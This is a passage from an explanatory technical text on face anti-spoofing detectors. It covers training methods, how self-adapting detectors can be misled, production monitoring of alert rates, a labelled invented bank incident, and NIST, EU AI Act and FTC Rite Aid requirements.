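If the scores of live faces and attacks overlap, no threshold will separate them and the detector itself has to improve. Domain generalisation tries to prevent the problem by training on several labelled datasets and discouraging the network from using whatever distinguishes them. Jia, Zhang, Shan and Chen introduced a version in 2020 that treats live faces and attacks differently. It pulls live faces from all datasets together, but it doesn't do the same for attacks, because a glossy print and a tablet screen have little in common. The loss is

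L = L_class + λ₁ × L_triplet − λ₂ × L_dataset

L_class is the ordinary live-or-spoof loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other terms. For the triplet term, all live faces form one group and the attacks from each dataset form a group of their own. The software picks an image a, another image p from the same group and an image n from a different group. With d for the distance between embeddings and m for a required margin,

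L_triplet = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Suppose a live face is 0.6 away from a live face in another dataset but only 0.5 away from an attack filmed in the same room. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.2, so training moves the two live faces closer together and the attack farther away.

L_dataset is the loss of a helper network that predicts which dataset a live face came from. The helper learns to lower this loss, while the main network learns to raise it by removing features that reveal the dataset. With three equally common datasets, a helper that assigns each one equal probability has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

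The 2020 method averaged an HTER of 11.3% in the test that holds out one of the four datasets. It needs labelled live faces and attacks from several collections, and it can learn to ignore only the differences between them. If everyone in the training data sat still in front of a phone, training does not teach the network to ignore the blur of someone walking.

Developers can also create the groups artificially. Ramachandra and colleagues sorted their training images into nine groups by simple properties such as brightness and blur, and trained the detector to ignore the differences between groups. When the detector was trained on people walking and tested on people in cars, its ACER was 19.2% with this step and 29.0% without it, though the small number of masks makes this improvement uncertain too.

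### Modelling live faces alone

One-class detectors need only live faces for training. They learn what these faces normally look like and flag anything unusual, so in principle they can catch an attack nobody has thought of. A simple version averages the embeddings of live faces to get c, then flags a new image with embedding z if ‖z − c‖ exceeds a threshold.

A detector that flags images too far from the average live face can wrongly flag honest users whose images are unusual. Suppose the distances for live faces follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the detector flags any distance above 0.55. It will flag about 0.1% of honest users. If a new camera raises every distance by 0.07, it will flag 5.5%. Wearing a scarf can also raise the distance, as can belonging to a group missing from the training data. The detector can also miss attacks, because a very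 good mask may be close enough to the average live face to pass.

DINOFAS reduces this problem by also training on attacks, so the network learns which kinds of differences matter. But it then needs labelled attacks again.

*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) uses text in place of attack images. The method trains on live faces from one dataset and uses a vision-language model to generate prompts for possible spoofs. It makes these prompts differ from the live faces, and from one another so that they cover different kinds of attack. The researchers report strong results on nine datasets. The prompts can probably represent only clues the model learned in its original training, so a spoof made from a material that rarely appears in web pictures may still go undetected.

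Text-prompt methods that do train on attacks have a related weakness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CPG-PAD*, point out that words can describe the edge of a photo or a moiré pattern, but can hardly describe a subtle distortion of the face's shape or a mismatch between lighting and reflection. Prompts trained only with the labels "real" and "fake" can also learn shortcuts specific to a dataset. The researchers therefore cut images into small patches, search the model's own features for recurring visual patterns, and train the prompts to respond to the regions where those patterns appear. This still requires labelled live faces and attacks.

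### Adapting to unlabelled traffic

A live service collects many images from the cameras and users its detector has to handle, but the images have no labels. In test-time adaptation, the detector labels them itself. *Online Adaptive Personalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) describes a common rule, in which the software labels each video frame by whether its score is above or below the threshold, then trains the detector further on those labels. If the detector is already right most of the time, it can learn that a user's dim kitchen is normal.

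If it accepts an attack, however, it learns that the attack is a live face. Suppose it gives a screen replay a 55% probability of being live, and the threshold is 50%. The replay passes, gets the label "live" and becomes a training example. In a simple linear classifier, each update then changes the probability p according to

new log-odds = old log-odds + step × (1 − p)

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). With a step of 0.5, three updates raise the probability from 55% to 60%, 65% and then 69%. The updates also affect the scores of similar images. If they raise another replay's log-odds by 90% as much, its score rises from 48%, which fails, to 61%, which passes. The updates have trained the detector to accept the attack under way, much as a wrong match can alter a face template that updates itself.

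Voting among neighbouring frames doesn't solve this. The 2022 method gives each frame the majority label within a window of 30 frames, or about one second. If the detector passes 16 frames of a replay as live, the vote also changes the 14 it had judged correctly to "live", so all 30 become wrongly labelled examples.

The danger depends on how much of the recent data comes from attackers. If one session in 2,000 is an attack and the detector misses 5% of attacks, about one accepted session in 40,000 is an attack, which would hardly affect a detector shared by all users. But a detector that adapts to a single user's video may learn only from the attack for several seconds.

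Rejected sessions cause the opposite problem. In the earlier airport example, 99% of the sessions labelled as attacks came from honest users. Training on those labels would teach the detector to reject people it had already misclassified. *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation*, a 2025 paper, lists such noisy labels among the problems it addresses. Training only on high-confidence labels should remove many borderline mistakes, but it would still include any mask that the detector confidently classifies as skin.

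A safer approach adjusts the image and leaves the detector unchanged. *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) re-expresses the style of each unfamiliar image as a mixture of styles from the training data. It needs no other data from the new site, and attackers can't alter the detector through the images they submit, because the detector doesn't learn from them. But the adjustment could also remove clues to an attack, such as the bluish tint of a screen. In the smart-glasses test, a method called TTSP, apparently the same one, missed 88% of attacks by people walking when its threshold was meant to miss 1% of attacks in cars. This figure is also uncertain because the test included few masks.

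Operators can also collect a few reliable labels at the new site. *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) considers a client who has a handful of labelled images and no access to the vendor's model. Its method compares new images with typical examples of each class, and creates artificial examples between the available ones to improve the boundary between classes. Staff can supply the labels by presenting their own faces and some staged attacks. This prevents a real attacker from choosing the labels, but the adapted detector learns only about the attack instruments that staff tried.

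### Adding new attacks without forgetting old ones

Operators can update a detector by training it on labelled examples of a new attack, but this changes weights the detector uses to recognise older attacks, and its performance on those can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection* by training detectors on prints from OULU-NPU and then on screen replays from another dataset, SiW.

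| Training method | HTER on the old prints | HTER on the new replays |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets together | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| One after the other, without protection | 14.18% | 0.13% |
| One after the other, with Li and colleagues' method | 0.84% | 0.17% |

An operator who tested only the new attack would consider the unprotected update a success.

Continual learning aims to add new knowledge while keeping the old. Its simplest form is replay, which in this context means reusing old training examples and has nothing to do with screen replays. The developer stores labelled images of earlier attacks and live faces and mixes them into each training batch:

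L = L_new + β × L_old

L_old is the loss on the stored images, and β is its weight. If the detector starts to miss prints again, L_old rises and training corrects the error. The method does not preserve detection of any attack missing from the stored sample, and wrong labels in the store harm the detector with every update.

*Rehearsal-Free Domain Continual Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) argues against replay because storing face images takes up space and creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues add that privacy law typically requires strict safeguards and explicit consent to keep users' images for this purpose. An operator can avoid much of the privacy problem by storing staged attacks and live images from consenting staff, though staff may not represent its customers well.

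The alternative is to protect the weights that mattered most for earlier attacks. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing them:

L = L_new + ½ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the earlier loss was to it. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if its F is 10, but 0.0005 if its F is 0.1. During the update, the developer needs the old weights and their F values but not the old images.

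The penalty restricts more of the network with every new attack, which eventually makes it hard to learn anything else. Li and colleagues therefore protect only the half of the weights that matter most for each earlier dataset, and learn separate prompts for each dataset. After training on four datasets in turn, their detector had an HTER of 2.4% on the first, compared with 9.8% for unprotected training. It did worse on the newest dataset, with 2.6% compared with 0.0%. When they trained it on three of the datasets in turn and tested it on the fourth, it averaged 7.3%, lower than DINOFAS's 9.1%, even though DINOFAS could train on all three at once.

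These experiments provide correct labels and mark where each new dataset begins, but a live service has neither. *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (2021) tries to find new attacks automatically by flagging embeddings that lie outside the training data, and updates the detector with replay. It leaves wrong labels and gradual changes to future research. An honest user with a new phone may also produce an unfamiliar embedding, so someone has to check the flagged sessions before using them to update the detector.

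No published study seems to have tested any of these remedies on a live service over time. Vendors presumably retrain their detectors regularly, but they rarely publish error rates from before and after an update. Until they do, an operator can keep a fixed set of staged attacks and genuine face presentations recorded on its own cameras, and test every new version of the detector on this set as well as on any new attack.

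## Monitoring and responding in production

Suppose an online bank runs presentation attack detection (PAD) on a million sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 is an attack. PAD flags 0.5% of honest sessions (BPCER) and misses 1.7% of attacks (APCER), which is about as good as the best passive system in the 2025 rally. It catches about 98 of the 100 attacks but flags about 5,000 honest sessions. The bank gets about 5,100 alerts a day, and only 1.9% of them are attacks.

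Catching the two attacks the detector misses would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 2.0%, while halving the BPCER, the rate at which it flags genuine users as attacks, would raise it to 3.8%. At the current BPCER, spending two minutes on each alert would take staff 170 hours a day, the full-time work of about 21 people.

### What alert counts can show

If attacks triple, the 200 extra attacks add about 197 alerts. Even if nothing changes, the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √5,100 ≈ 71. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off on about 40% of the days with tripled attacks. A smaller service has to wait much longer for the extra alerts to stand out:

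| Sessions a day | Normal alerts | Standard deviation from chance | Extra alerts if attacks triple | Days until the total is three standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51 | 7 | 2 | About 120 |
| 100,000 | 510 | 23 | 20 | About 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,100 | 71 | 197 | 2 |

Daily alert counts vary more than chance alone would predict, because weather, holidays and new phones change the pictures that customers take. If the BPCER varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5% of its value, that alone gives the bank's daily count a standard deviation of about 250 alerts, and the total standard deviation rises to 260. Tripling the attacks would then raise the count by less than one standard deviation. More sessions don't help, because this variation grows in proportion to the traffic. An operator should therefore set its alarm limits from the spread of past daily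 counts, ideally for the same day of the week.

Honest customers can also cause a rise of the same size. If one phone model accounts for 5% of sessions and a system update raises the BPCER on that model from 0.5% to 0.9%, the bank gets 200 more alerts a day.

Attacks that PAD misses don't raise alerts. If all the attackers switched to a mask that always passed, 100 attacks a day would get past PAD and the daily alert count would fall by 98, which the bank would hardly notice. Alert counts are good for spotting a faulty camera or app, and they can reveal a large wave of attacks that the detector recognises, but they are almost useless for estimating how many attacks succeed.

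### Telling drift from an attack

When PAD rejections rise, the operator should first split them by phone model, app version, site and user group. Drift tends to affect many unrelated people who share the same equipment or software, whereas attackers tend to reuse devices, pictures and rooms.

| Where the extra alerts occur | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One app version, many customers | A software change |
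| One phone model, all app versions | A new camera or an update from the phone's maker |
| One gate, at certain hours | Sunlight, a failed lamp or a dirty lens |
| One user group, on all phones | A detector that works poorly for that group |
| A few devices, many accounts | An attack, or a tablet that branch staff use to enrol customers |

The overall BPCER can also rise when no group's rate has changed. Suppose PAD flags 2% of honest sessions on old phones and 0.33% on newer ones. If the share of old phones grows from 10% to 20%, perhaps because the bank has taken over a smaller one, the overall BPCER rises from 0.5% to 0.67%. Comparing each group's rate with its own past rate shows that neither has changed.

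NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US federal rules for checking identities online, recommend device fingerprinting and velocity checks to find reused equipment. Device fingerprinting identifies a phone or computer by its hardware and software, and velocity checks look for an unusual number of transactions in a given period. Both can miss an attacker who keeps changing devices.

The operator can also search the alerts for one face under several names. Comparing 5,100 faces with each other takes 13 million comparisons, so even at a false match rate of one in a million, about 13 pairs of strangers will match. Twins can match too. NIST therefore requires a person to review the result before an identity provider refuses an enrolment because of such a search. When each fake shows a different victim, the operator can look for repeated backgrounds, although thousands of honest customers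 may also sit in front of a plain white wall.

#### Human review

Reviewing a random sample of alerts can reveal an increase in attacks sooner than counting alerts. In a sample of 500 alerts, the bank should normally find about ten attacks. If attacks triple, it should find about 28, far more than chance would explain. The increase would still be clear if reviewers mistook 2% of honest sessions for attacks, because they would then report about 19 attacks normally and 37 after the increase. The method fails if reviewers can't recognise the fakes.

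The sample should also include accepted sessions so that reviewers can catch a large failure. If a new injection tool produced 1% of all accepted sessions, a daily random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them on the first day. At normal attack rates, the sample is too small to measure how many attacks PAD misses. Only about two of the bank's 995,000 daily accepted sessions are attacks, so the sample would include one about once every 600 days, and finding none on a given day is consistent with up to 3,000 missed attacks.

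Reviewers can use their time better by mainly checking accepted sessions that scored close to the threshold. If they check one in ten of the 10,000 highest-scoring accepted sessions and one in 1,000 of the rest, each attack found in the first group counts as ten in the estimated total, and each one in the second counts as 1,000. Reviewers should not know which sessions PAD flagged, because that would influence their verdict. Including a few staged attacks shows how many attacks reviewers miss.

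#### Test attacks and reference recordings

The direct way to measure APCER is to stage attacks on the live service, because the operator then knows which sessions are attacks. Staff present prints, screens and masks to the real app, using their own accounts and several phone models. The software has to mark these sessions so that they aren't counted in the fraud statistics or used to update a template or train the detector.

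A weekly round of 50 test attacks would produce about one miss at an APCER of 1.7%. If an update raised the APCER to 20%, the next round would produce about ten. A rise to only 5% would take about three months to confirm, by which time the total would be roughly 30 misses instead of the ten expected at 1.7%. Staff should add new attack instruments to the tests as they appear. NIST also recommends periodic independent tests of fraud defences, such as exercises in which outside experts play the attacker.

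To distinguish software changes from other causes, the operator runs the same recordings of genuine sessions and staged attacks through the software every night and compares the scores with the previous night's. Unchanged software should give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. If live rejections rise while these scores stay the same, the cause lies in the cameras, the users or the attacks. If the scores change, someone has changed the software or its settings, perhaps a vendor who didn't announce it.

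The replay tests only the steps after the point where the recordings enter. If they enter on the server, it can't detect a change in how the phone app crops or compresses pictures.

### An invented incident

The following incident at the same bank is invented. On a Tuesday, the bank gets 7,400 alerts instead of 5,100. Its count normally varies by 260, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The fraud team suspects injected video, because criminals have been selling tools for Android phones. The bank released a new version of its app to a fifth of its customers on Monday evening, so an analyst splits the alerts by version and phone:

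| App version and phone | Sessions | Alerts | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, all phones | 800,000 | 4,080 | 0.51% |
| New version, iPhone | 100,000 | 510 | 0.51% |
| New version, Android | 100,000 | 2,810 | 2.81% |

All the extra alerts come from Android phones running the new version of the app. This could mean an attack on Android or a fault in the app, so the analyst looks at the devices. The 2,810 alerts come from about 2,700 phones, nearly all with a single account. Reviewers check a random sample of 300 alerts and find one attack, which is about usual for that many sessions. The rest appear to come from ordinary customers.

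The reference recordings give the same scores as on Sunday, which rules out a change to the detector on the server. When engineers pass the recordings through the new Android app before scoring them, PAD flags 2.8% of the genuine ones instead of 0.5%. The new app compresses selfies much more heavily because a developer wanted to save customers' mobile data. The compression smooths the skin and leaves faint square blocks, which the detector mistakes for signs of a printed photo.

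Someone proposes raising the PAD threshold for Android until the alerts return to normal. Before deciding, the bank has staff present 200 printed and on-screen faces to the affected phones. PAD misses 14, up from three of 200 in the last test of the old version. The compression has removed traces of spoofs along with details of real skin, so a higher threshold would have let even more attacks through.

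The bank restores the old compression setting remotely, and alerts return to normal the next day. Rescoring Tuesday's pictures can't recover the lost detail. At the usual attack rate, the affected phones would have handled about ten attacks that day, and with an APCER of 7%, there is a fair chance that at least one got past PAD. The bank therefore asks affected customers who opened an account or changed their payment details on Tuesday to complete a second check.

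### Responding without locking out honest users

Changing the threshold is quick, but it usually costs honest users far more than it costs attackers. If q is the share of sessions that are attacks,

extra honest users flagged per extra attack caught = ((1 − q) × rise in BPCER) / (q × fall in APCER)

Suppose a stricter threshold raises BPCER from 0.5% to 1.0% and lowers APCER from 1.7% to 1.2%. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, the bank flags about 10,000 more honest customers for every extra attack it catches. During a wave of 5,000 attacks a day, it flags about 200 for each one. A stricter threshold can therefore make sense for a few days, especially if the bank limits it to the affected app version or type of transaction. The bank should set an end date in advance, because people easily forget emergency settings.

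Operators can instead give flagged customers a step-up check, an additional proof of identity such as a passcode, a document chip or a video call. If 5% of honest customers fail this check, only 250 of the 5,000 flagged each day still need help from staff. But if 10% of attackers pass it, ten of the 98 whom PAD caught now get in, along with the two it missed. This in effect raises the APCER from 1.7% to 11.5%. The second check has to be strong enough for the account it protects, and it should require something that an attacker can't get from a picture of the victim.

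The same applies to fallback routes for people who can't complete the face check, because attackers will look for the weakest route. NIST recommends that providers offer applicants who fail automated fraud checks a trusted referee, a trained person who can consider their case. The referee must receive a summary of what went wrong. An official document on the phone can be another fallback. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that the US government's login service added digital driving licences in September 2026.

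Limiting retries matters because each one gives an attacker another chance. Honest users also need a few, so after the second or third failure it is better to offer another way to verify identity than to lock the account.

### Trying out, releasing and withdrawing a new model

When the detector itself is the cause, the operator needs a new model and has to test whether it is better before relying on it. In a shadow trial, both models score the same live sessions, but the operator acts only on the old model's scores. The operator can then see how the new model performs with real cameras and customers without its errors harming anyone.

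Counting alerts isn't enough to judge the result. Suppose the two models flag these sessions in one day:

| | Sessions | Attacks found in a random sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 3,000 | – |
| Old model only | 2,100 | 3 |
| New model only | 900 | 0 |

The new model raises 1,200 fewer alerts, but it would have let through three attacks in the sample of 300 sessions. At that rate, it would have let through about 21 attacks across all 2,100 sessions, which would be a serious failure on a day with 100 attacks. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 61, so the operator should run several hundred staged attacks through both models before deciding.

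A shadow trial also can't show how users react. If the new system asks people to move closer or hold the phone differently, the operator can only learn whether they manage it by releasing the system to some of them. In a staged release, perhaps 1% of customers get the new version first, then 10%, then half and finally everyone. At the 1% stage, the bank has 10,000 sessions a day. A doubling of BPCER raises daily alerts from 51 to about 101, which is obvious after one day. A rise of a tenth takes about 18 days to detect at this stage and two days at the 10% stage. In the invented incident, a release to 1% would have produced about 166 alerts instead of 51 and affected a twentieth as many people.

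The operator should randomly choose the first customers to receive a new model. People who install updates immediately tend to have newer phones, so their results may look better than everyone else's. The operator should also assign the model by account. If each session got a random model, an attacker could keep trying until the weaker one came up. A 1% release includes only about one real attack a day, so the operator still needs staged attacks to measure the APCER.

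Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if the bank has kept the old model together with its threshold, image settings and software libraries. For a matcher, the bank also needs templates from the old model for everyone who enrolled during the release, because the two models' embeddings aren't comparable. The simplest way to get these is to create both old and new templates at each enrollment until the release is finished.

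Operators can avoid arguments during an incident by agreeing on the conditions for rollback beforehand. One rule might be to withdraw the new version if its alert rate is more than 50% above the old version's for a day, or if it misses more than 5% of staged attacks. Rolling back also restores the old version's weaknesses, so if the update was meant to stop attacks using a new type of mask, the operator needs another defence against them before withdrawing the update.

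### Keeping as few face images as possible

Most monitoring needs only scores, software versions, phone models and outcomes, but human reviewers need pictures, most of which show honest people. In the bank's case, 98% of flagged sessions belong to ordinary customers.

If the bank kept one picture from every session, it would have 365 million after a year. If each day it keeps one from each of the 5,100 flagged sessions and from 1,000 others chosen at random, and deletes them after 30 days, it never holds more than about 183,000. But some victims discover a fraud only after the picture has been deleted. The bank can keep pictures longer for disputed sessions and open investigations, and otherwise rely on the stored scores.

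Reviewers should see a picture without the customer's name unless they need the name, and the system should record who opened the picture. Permission to use an image for fraud review doesn't automatically extend to training a new detector. A record of which images trained which model is also worth keeping, because a regulator may order the operator to delete both the images and the model.

### NIST's requirements

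NIST finalised the current guidelines in July 2025. The volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, covers companies and agencies that confirm who someone is before giving them an online account for federal services. Others can follow it voluntarily. It sets these limits for one-to-one matching and spoof detection:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 1 in 100 |
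| Difference between groups | No group more than 25% worse than the whole population |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Below 7% |

The provider must use one fixed threshold for everybody. It must have independent bodies test its matching and attack detection periodically, and assess performance under conditions close to real use, including on the devices its users are likely to have. It must also publish the results. The volume only recommends in-house testing whenever the vendor updates its software, and it doesn't specify how often the independent tests must take place, so a provider could meet the minimum and still run an untested update for months.

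The IAPAR limit is fairly lenient. By the rule of three, if about 43 attacks with one species of instrument all fail, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the IAPAR for that species is below 7%. The limit on group differences is much harder to check. Measuring an error rate to within 25% requires observing about 61 errors. With an FNMR of 0.6%, that means about 10,000 independent attempts by honest users in each group, and with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, about 600,000 independent comparisons.

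The guidelines also set requirements for daily operation. Providers must monitor whether their fraud checks still work. Agencies that rely on a provider must periodically review its fraud controls and adjust thresholds. To counter injection attacks, providers need technical controls, such as checks for virtual cameras and emulators, to be more confident that a real camera produced the picture. They must examine the submitted media for signs of manipulation, and should have people review some of it to correct the software's mistakes. Applicants must have an easy way to complain and get a problem fixed. Providers must process only the personal data they need, and publish how long they keep biometric data and how they delete it.

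Among other additions, the NIST (2025) revision includes recommended metrics for continuous evaluation. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the certification body Kantara has turned the requirements into items an assessor can check.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its monitoring duties on high-risk systems, and much everyday face recognition falls outside its high-risk category for identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system as remote biometric identification only if it is meant to identify people, does so without their active involvement (typically at a distance), and compares them with a reference database.

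The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists phone unlock, bank login and entry to secure premises as outside this category. The category includes a system that searches a database for a face from a stadium's CCTV, but not a camera at the stadium entrance that looks for banned fans, because visitors step in front of it to get in. Two operators with the same matcher and drift can therefore have very different duties.

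For a high-risk system, the provider has to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. It has to follow a written monitoring plan. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, has its own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must:

- monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it
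- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities if use of the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, and suspend that use
- report serious incidents immediately.

These monitoring duties don't require police forces to share sensitive operational data, so a provider may learn little about how its watchlist cameras perform.

The start dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The dates that matter for remote face identification are:

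| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act became generally applicable |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, technical requirements and deployers' duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems, has formally applied since August 2026 because the amendment didn't postpone its chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the duty as already applicable to providers of AI in certain regulated products, even though the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start only in August 2028. For remote face identification, the classification and the requirements that monitoring has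 to check start in December 2027, so the duty can hardly have much practical effect before then. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July amendment, notes that the Commission had not yet published the final guidance.

Except for those intended for public authorities, systems on the market before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear from the Act whether a new matching network or a retrained spoof detector counts as a significant change. If so, a private operator could avoid the new duties by keeping its old software, even though the evidence on drift supports updating it.

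The amendment makes it easier to check error rates by group. Providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, won't suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Age and gender aren't sensitive data under the data-protection rule that the European Commission cites, so an operator can split its alerts by age and gender without meeting these conditions.

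### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid shows that an operator can face legal action if it doesn't track its errors. The pharmacy chain used face recognition from 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC (2023). Its staff could report a "bad match", but the company didn't make sure that they did, so it had no reliable count of its false alarms. A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

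Besides the five-year ban on face recognition in its shops, the FTC's *Decision and Order* gave the company 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos it had used with the system. The company also had to delete any models or algorithms derived from them.

After the ban, Rite Aid may use face recognition only with a monitoring programme. It has to assess the risks in writing before it starts and at least every 12 months afterwards. Each assessment must cover what happens to customers when the system is wrong, whether the accuracy tests took place under conditions like those in the shops, and how the particular cameras and software could affect errors. The review of cameras and software would include most of the equipment changes that cause drift. If the company can't control the risks, it has to stop using the system, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

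The FTC also requires Rite Aid to tell customers about the technology, answer their complaints in writing and delete biometric data within five years. The company's chief executive must certify every year that it is following the order. These terms bind only Rite Aid, but they are a detailed public statement of what the FTC expects from shops that use face recognition on customers.
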